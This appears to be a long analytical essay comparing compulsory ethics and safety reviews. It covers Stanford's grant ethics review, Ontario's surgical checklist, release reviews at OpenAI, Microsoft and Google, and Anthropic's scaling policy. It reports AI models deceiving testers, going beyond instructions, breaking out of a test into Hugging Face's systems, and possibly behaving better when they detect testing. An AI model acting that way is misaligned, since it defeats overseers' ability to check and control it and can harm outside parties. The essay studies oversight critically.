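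Another team wanted to measure stress at work with sensors that an oppressive employer could use to watch its staff. The panel asked what design features would prevent this. The researchers' reply covered data protection but not what might happen once a company sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This might influence other engineers, but it doesn't change what the researchers build.

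### What the researchers reported

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked all six of the large teams and ten of the seed teams (29%) to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported all 41 projects. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Everyone who replied was willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Among those the review panel had asked for a response, 67% said so. *Ethics and society review* (2021), the team's article in PNAS, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so the true share could be well below or well above half.

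In interviews with 16 of the researchers, only four could name a specific change they had made. One of them, an engineer, said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design, and the last had already collected the data that the panel asked about. Some of the 58% probably felt influenced without changing anything they could identify.

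The interviews also suggest why researchers put up with the review. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up harmful uses of its technology because they did not want the panel to find an obvious one they had missed. An earth scientist recalled the panel asking how the team would share its sea-level findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers answered that living close to the ice does not make a community's sea level rise more, and the panel accepted this. The scientist said that if the panel had insisted on an answer just to complete the form, the researchers would have been "servicing a bureaucratic process". Tyler's theory of procedural justice predicts that the scientist would accept the review, since the panel listened and changed its mind. Another engineer called part of the exchange "busy work" after several rounds of letters that were never going to affect the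 design.

All of this evidence is self-reported. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few had chosen the grant programme because of the review. The researchers also had reason to be polite about a process run by colleagues for a funder they might need again. To reduce this problem, people from outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews.

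The panel's purpose also makes the high approval hard to interpret. HAI had already decided it wanted to fund these projects, and the panel was trying to help them go ahead. Stanford University's instructions to applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, describe the panel's role as "a coach, not a reviewer". At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, but the panel refused none, so the survey could not show how researchers would feel about a review that had denied them a grant. No one compared the finished projects with what the researchers had promised.

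### Later years and other institutions

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a letter from the review's organisers to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The letter gives no new figures on how many projects changed, but it describes one team that planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the ESR's instructions made the researchers realise that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. When the panel asked for stronger precautions, the team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the ESR for more help without being told to.

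The review is still compulsory for Stanford HAI's seed grants. *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 awards of up to $75,000, requires a one-page ESR statement, and lists the review's recommendation among the selection criteria. Winners must file a final report on their findings, impact and publications. The call does not require them to report on their ESR commitments, although Bernstein and colleagues had planned to check these each year.

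Other institutions have shown interest in the scheme, but there is little evidence that they have copied it. Stanford University's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023) says that several major technology companies, which it does not name, were using the ESR as a model, and that the European Commission's ethics service was learning from it. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel had also received requests for advice outside the formal grant process.

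Ethics review before funding already existed elsewhere. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme filled in an ethics checklist, and independent experts screened many of the proposals that had done well on merit. In the US, a 2022 law published on GovInfo gave NSF two years to require applicants to discuss ethical and societal considerations. NSF was still collecting suggestions on how to do this three months after the deadline, when the Stanford organisers wrote their letter.

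A national funder would have far more proposals to review than HAI does. David Magnus, one of the ESR's founders, contrasted the first year's 35 or 40 proposals with the 400 or 4,000 that a larger scheme might face. Bernstein and colleagues think that staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first and halve the number that professors have to read. While few funders take part, a researcher who dislikes the review can also lawfully avoid it by applying elsewhere. The organisers mention this option in answer to worries about academic freedom, but it limits the scheme's reach.

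### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team is meant to go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and operation beforehand and counts the instruments afterwards. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths and complications had fallen sharply after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks.

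From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a surgical checklist. Each hospital measured its own compliance. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, recorded whether staff had completed the list. Hospitals across the province reported 92% compliance for April to June 2010 and at least 98% afterwards.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records to compare patient outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. Each comparison period lasted three months, and they excluded the three months on either side of the change. The records covered 109,341 operations in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones.

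| Outcome | Before the checklist | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% |
| Complications, eight hospitals (2009) | 11.0% | 7.0% | 36% |
| Deaths, Ontario (95% confidence interval) | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) | 8% |
| Complications, Ontario (95% confidence interval) | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) | 1% |

The Ontario figures allow for differences in the patients' age, health and type of operation. Neither change was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise. If the small observed fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the second period, which would easily justify the few minutes a checklist takes. The study does show that any benefit in Ontario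 was much smaller than the one reported in 2009.

### Why Ontario gained so little

The hospitals may have complied mostly on paper. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, doubted the hospitals' figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is talking to someone else. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, based on direct observation of operations, found that checklist use was incomplete and varied between surgical specialties. Nobody made such observations across Ontario, so the gap between reported and real use there is unknown.

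Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete checklist, not clearly different for those with a partial one, and 57% higher for those with none. A 77% fall is too large to be believable as the effect of the checklist alone. Staff are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, and they can't complete it in the normal way if the patient dies during surgery, so the sickest patients end up in the groups with partial or missing checklists. The same problem may affect *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, which links a Brazilian hospital's checklist for heart surgery to a 62% reduction in deaths.

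Or staff may have used the list honestly but not learned to work together differently. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 had some special programme to introduce the checklist, but the province did not require formal team training. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits involved either extensive team training or a longer set of checks covering the whole hospital stay. An abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a twelve-part programme in South Carolina, built on the idea that surgical teams had to change their behaviour. Hospitals joined voluntarily, so their results would reflect their enthusiasm as well as the training. Enthusiasm alone did not seem to help in Ontario, where hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited.

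Urbach's follow-up may also have been too short to show a benefit, since it ended six months after each hospital adopted the list. A much longer Scottish study by Ramsay and colleagues, summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covered hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 and associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely cause. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may have contributed to the fall. The death rate also fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, which is evidence against the idea that the benefit takes years to appear. Urbach and colleagues also found similar results when they tried longer and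 shorter periods.

They counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, which could miss later ones. An Italian study cited in the Brazilian article found 27% fewer deaths within 90 days but no difference within 30 days.

Finally, the 2009 result may have overstated the checklist's benefit. Staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were studying them, which can temporarily improve people's work, and the study had no comparison group. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish their results. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. If only the first six had published, surgeons would have read only about improvements.

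Patients' lower initial risk does not explain much of the gap between Ontario's results and the 2009 estimate. About 60% of Ontario's operations did not involve a hospital stay, but among patients who did stay, the death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly above the 1.5% in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%.

An inflated first estimate is the best-supported of these explanations, because Ontario's data included nearly every hospital in the province and left little room for selective publication. Some later studies of single hospitals also found smaller benefits than the original 47%. The Brazilian article cites a 23% fall in deaths in Australia, and *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports almost 30% lower odds of death at a hospital in Chile. Compliance that exists only on paper may well account for some of the remaining gap,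 but Urbach's study could not test this. When nearly every hospital reports 99% or 100% compliance, it is impossible to tell from the figure which hospitals use the checklist well and which only tick the boxes. To learn how much each explanation matters, observers could score a random sample of operations, and the province could randomly assign some hospitals to receive team training.

### What a rule can secure by itself

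Compulsory review can bring in people who would never volunteer. Among the Stanford researchers whose projects the panel passed without further questions, 37% said they would go through the review again only if they had to. Under a voluntary scheme, they would have skipped the review and missed any risks the panel pointed out to them. A rule can also set when the review happens, which at Stanford is before researchers have spent the grant.

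Requiring a review cannot make people do it carefully. Ontario's rule was especially weak here because hospitals judged their own compliance and a low figure would have embarrassed them in public. At Stanford, applicants have to satisfy readers from outside their team, who can ask again if an answer is empty. But those readers judge a plan, and they lose their main leverage when HAI releases the money. HAI could keep that leverage for longer by paying in instalments and asking before each one what the researchers had done about their commitments.

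Applicants can come to treat even a panel's questions as a form to fill in. Many wanted more examples and more specific prompts, though one social scientist warned that the statements could become "template-y". The organisers responded with a list of common risks and suitable answers. The list helped the chemistry team recognise a danger, but applicants can also copy from it. One suggested commitment is to use the "bully pulpit" of Stanford researchers to promote privacy in papers and talks, much the same promise the panel had accepted from the stress-sensing team.

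## Release reviews at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

AI companies have compulsory reviews too, but they impose them on themselves. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival, while a Stanford team loses very little by waiting two weeks for the ethics panel.

### From testing to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a review of three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology, for example, if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical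 model could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Testers can therefore stop a launch only by persuading their superiors with their results.

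A launch date can affect every step of a review like this.

| Step | Who does it | What can hold up the launch | Effect of a close launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a full review is needed | Managers | Treating the model as a new release | Managers may prefer to call it a test or an experiment |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Staff and some outside specialists | A result above a threshold | Testers have less time, or test an unfinished version |
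| Testing the safeguards | Staff and some outside specialists | A way around them | Engineers have less time to fix faults and test again |
| Making the decision | Senior staff, then executives | A refusal by executives | Refusing costs more once customers expect the product |
| Publishing the results | The company | Usually nothing | The report may come out after the model |

Rushed testing tends to make a model look safer than it is. One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but repeated failures don't prove that it lacks one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists an intention to avoid underestimating models' capabilities among the elements that companies' policies share.

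### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, reports that in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. Roose's source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard about the missing approval from others. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely.

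Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, the company acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was proud of its safety record.

OpenAI's own directors had not known about the test either. Like an IRB, directors depend on the people they oversee for information. The journalist Keach Hagey reports, in a 2025 Wall Street Journal extract from her book on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned the test. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and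 found that the joint board had approved only one.

The board was supposed to examine the model before any member of the public saw it, and the users in the Indian test were members of the public. The people who ran the test may not have thought of it as a release, because engineers often try a new feature on a few users before launching it. If Kokotajlo is right about what followed, Microsoft also faced no consequences for skipping the review.

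### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), Pranshu Verma and two colleagues at the Washington Post reported that the safety team had to fit its new tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told them. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the schedule was tight and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company "didn't cut corners", but that the launch had been stressful for staff.

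That September, Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal reported that the staff had nine days to test the model and worked up to 20 hours a day. According to her sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI's report on the model, published in August, rated its overall risk "medium", the highest rating the company's rules then allowed for a release. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and it's unclear whether a longer test would have changed the decision. But if Seetharaman's sources are right, OpenAI got an important result only after the public had started using the model.

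By 2025, short safety tests had apparently become normal at OpenAI. Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers were getting days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Some people testing a later model, o3, had less than a week. A former employee criticised the company for testing earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released.

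OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the released ones. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the article, OpenAI issued the current version of its framework, which calls for tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, along with occasional deeper checks.

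The argument about automation is partly right. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success would be 64% in 50 attempts and more than 99% in 300. A computer may get through 300 attempts in a day, so a short automated test can measure a known danger better than weeks of manual work. But it can't find a danger that nobody has written a test for. Experts have to find those by exploring the model, which takes time and is probably why some of GPT-4's capabilities took two months to appear.

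### Google's late model card

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, a product head for Gemini, told Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025).

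Google published a six-page model card on April 16, three weeks after the release, when anyone with a free account could already use the model. Outside experts complained that the card contained little about safety. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment it made in Seoul in 2024. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

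Because the card was late, outsiders could not check Google's tests while the public was already using the model, though the delay doesn't show that Google tested the model late. The "experimental" label mattered because Google's framework of February 2025 also used general availability as its trigger. If a model reached one of the framework's danger levels, a review body had to approve the safeguards before general availability. Calling a public release experimental therefore resembles calling a hospital study "quality improvement". Google may have had good reasons to want early feedback, but the label doesn't change how dangerous a model is. Google's technical report in June stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert level for cyberattacks, which is set below the framework's danger level to give early warning.

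### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the company had expected a large improvement in the model's ability to work without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes her as wanting development to be safe both inside the company and when a model reaches users.

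This time the test results did stop a launch. Cancelling also cost OpenAI less than it would have in 2024. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so its customers already had a new model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It probably lost weeks of sales of a better product, but that loss was not ruinous.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reported that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because they may not notice when a company postpones a launch it never announced.

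### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI's published thresholds don't fully explain the cancellation. The 2025 framework lists deception as a subject that needs more research, not as one of its three main risk categories. But if a model is High or Critical in a main category, its safeguards must still work against any deception that testers find. This condition gave reviewers grounds for objecting to GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not automatically bar the model.

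In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed in August that early tests suggested GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), suspended its largest planned training run of that kind. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Accepting that overhead goes beyond paper compliance, though OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

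The board's safety committee had also gained formal power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Delaware's attorney general set out the committee's authority. The committee can halt a release even when the company's thresholds would permit it. It's unclear whether it had any part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the 2025 framework, top management still makes the ordinary decisions.

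Governments had also begun to press OpenAI. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). California and the European Union already had rules on how large developers manage and disclose serious risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, explained how the company would meet them.

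The July breach is the most likely reason for the stricter reviews, since OpenAI links the two. The breach had harmed another company, so nobody could dismiss the danger as speculation. But new rules, a stronger committee and government pressure all came within a year, and one cancelled model is not enough evidence to tell how much each of them mattered. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have behaved worse than earlier models, in which case the reviewers of 2024 might have stopped it too.

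### Models that never reach a release review

OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. A review that starts when a company prepares a launch would never have examined that model.

A review tied to public release can miss models that AI companies build only for research, and it may come after employees have started using others. These models may write the company's software or run experiments, so their mistakes can do damage before any customer uses them. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly closed this gap. It required safeguards during development for models rated Critical, and protection against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cyberattack capability. Less capable models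 could fall outside both requirements.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". In his view, missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not name one (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the breach.

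OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the July test was run this way because safeguards would keep testers from learning the worst a model can do. Testing for dangerous capabilities can therefore be hazardous itself, like growing a virus to find out how well it spreads. A biosafety committee would review the virus experiment before it began, but a release review examines only the results of a model's tests.

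OpenAI now requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, testers check whether it tries to get around security limits. They also replay records of earlier programming jobs to see how it behaves. Before a public release, they run more tests, review any alarms the model set off during internal use, and publish the results. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage.

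An internal gate of this kind would catch some models that a release review misses. It would also let reviewers raise objections before the sales staff have a launch date. But the company still controls each gate, and a model can cause harm while it is still in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced training runs. The company called the strictest version of this requirement an aspiration.

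*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that four outside organisations agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models during training and internal use. Their access appears much narrower than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported.

### When employees want more restraint

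In most of the university cases, a committee or safety officer held up researchers who wanted to get on with their work. At AI companies, the technical staff are often the ones asking for delay. A former researcher exposed the test in India, and employees complained about the hurried testing of GPT-4o.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported a wider split at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises the report. Many researchers thought their executives were putting the race with competitors ahead of safety, and some wanted the companies to pause training new models. Their worries were mainly about models the public had not yet seen. Others were confident that people could keep control of much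 stronger systems.

Some researchers also feared that models can detect when they are being tested and behave better during the test. Such a model could pass a long review as easily as a short one, so giving testers more time would not be enough to make a release review reliable.

Executives at both companies defend their pace by citing possible medical and scientific advances and the risk that China would overtake the United States. These are serious arguments, but the benefits are still forecasts, and the executives also gain from growth. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down.

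The interviews don't show how many employees want more restraint, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Some engineers may well find safety reviews as tiresome as many professors find IRBs. Still, the complaints from 2022, 2024 and 2026 make it hard to argue that AI companies' main problem is technical staff who refuse to be checked.

Research on reluctant academics therefore applies only partly to companies. The findings about power probably apply. Inspectors at UCLA found the missing lab coats but couldn't make the professor act, and a company's testers may likewise find a fault that executives choose to accept. The findings about decoupling also apply, since a company can run every required test while planning the launch as if it already had the results.

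The findings about resentment are less useful here. Academics may cooperate more when a review board explains its decisions and listens to them, but an executive hurrying to beat Google will want to launch first however courteous the testers are. Good relations could still help testers get information from the engineers who build a model, but would not delay its release. A safety officer who can't persuade a professor can write to the head of department or the dean, but a tester who objects to the chief executive's launch date can take the objection only to the company's board or to outsiders, such as regulators and journalists.

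## Anthropic's scaling policy, breach reports and outside review

Anthropic has tried to give its employees and outsiders a formal part in checking its decisions. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and in September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first frontier safety frameworks. It has revised the policy eight times since, so outsiders can compare each version's commitments with the company's actions and with the commitments in the next version.

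### If-then commitments

The 2023 policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It also promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about such powerful models.

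Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped staff would build safeguards sooner if a launch depended on them. It also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that governments might turn them into law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade others to act.

To meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. This was substantive compliance because it changed the product. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy.

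### Lapses and looser rules

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four ways it had not fully met the letter of the rules. It issued version 2.0 of the policy at the same time.

| Lapse | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. | It extended the interval to six months. |
| It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment. | It stopped specifying tests in advance and now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. |
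| Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. | It began tracking these gaps systematically. |
| It had not designed the tests in one area to show a sixfold safety margin. | It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. |

Anthropic judged the lapses to pose minimal risk, and a three-day delay is indeed trivial. Outsiders might never have learned of the lapses if the company had not disclosed them. But in three of the four cases, it responded by relaxing the rule. Its reasons were plausible. The short deadline had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and nobody could measure the sixfold margin with confidence. Eastern's safety coordinators also adapted rules that didn't fit the work, but they knew the EPA would come back to check, whereas Anthropic both wrote its rules and decided which ones were unworkable.

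Critics charge that Anthropic loosens its rules when they begin to constrain it, and a change on May 14, 2025, supports them. In the month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insider. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the safeguards than because an employee stole the model. The argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing if the company had made it well before the deadline.

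### What replaced the promise to stop

Anthropic rewrote the policy in Version 3.0, issued on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

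The commitment to delay now applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches their precautions. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay when a rival is close behind and careless, but the company may still choose to.

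Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial it supported gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

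Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing the promise is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The argument is serious, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation covered by the promise had not yet arisen, so nobody could see whether the company would have kept it. On the other hand, a promise that managers expect to break invites what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a rule for show. Employees can hold the company to a weaker promise if the company means to keep it.

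Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, strengthening oversight in some ways and weakening it in others. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. It also required itself to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it dropped its promise to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

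### Reporting a breach

In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a new version of its policy on reporting breaches, and it published that version in March. Employees who are unsure whether something breaks the scaling policy can now ask informally. They can also make a formal report, under their own name or anonymously. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that Anthropic uses NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, for anonymous reports.

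The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receives and handles breach reports. Employees can choose to send a report to someone else, and the alternatives include at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, record its findings and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

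The board receives quarterly updates on reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so an investigator cannot hide a complaint from the directors just by deciding that it has no merit. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, learned of the test in India from an employee in a hallway. The informal questions may also help, since a researcher can check a doubtful case without accusing a colleague, much as researchers can use an IRB's clinics before they submit a study.

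The weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, who investigates reported breaches, also interprets the policy and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. An employee who thinks the company released a model improperly may therefore be complaining to someone who approved the release. Sam McCandlish, the officer in November 2026, was also a founder of Anthropic. The company bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in it, but does not require this of the person who investigates breaches. The board must hear promptly about a breach only if the company has confirmed it and it involves a material safety risk. Even then, Anthropic "may" tell the public but does not have to.

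AIWI points out that the channel is also limited to suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other illegal or improper conduct under other policies. Version 3.0 narrowed what counts as a breach. Anthropic must disclose missed roadmap goals in its Risk Reports, but missing one does not by itself break the policy because the goals are not binding.

There is hardly any public evidence that anyone has used the channel. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the number of reports, and the lapses it disclosed in 2024 came from the company's own review. Employees may see few breaches, resolve them in conversation or distrust the channel. If Anthropic published how many reports it received and confirmed each year, outsiders would have some idea of which explanation is right. Anthropic also plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its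 main procedures, but the review will not examine whether those procedures made anything safer.

### What outside reviewers found

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before version 3.0. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the company's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found its evidence generally clear. Both times Anthropic let the reviewers see an unredacted version.

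The next review was harsher. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

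METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence that emerged after the model's release supported that view. The review corrected Anthropic's reasoning without changing its conclusion. METR expected the company to revise the public report in response.

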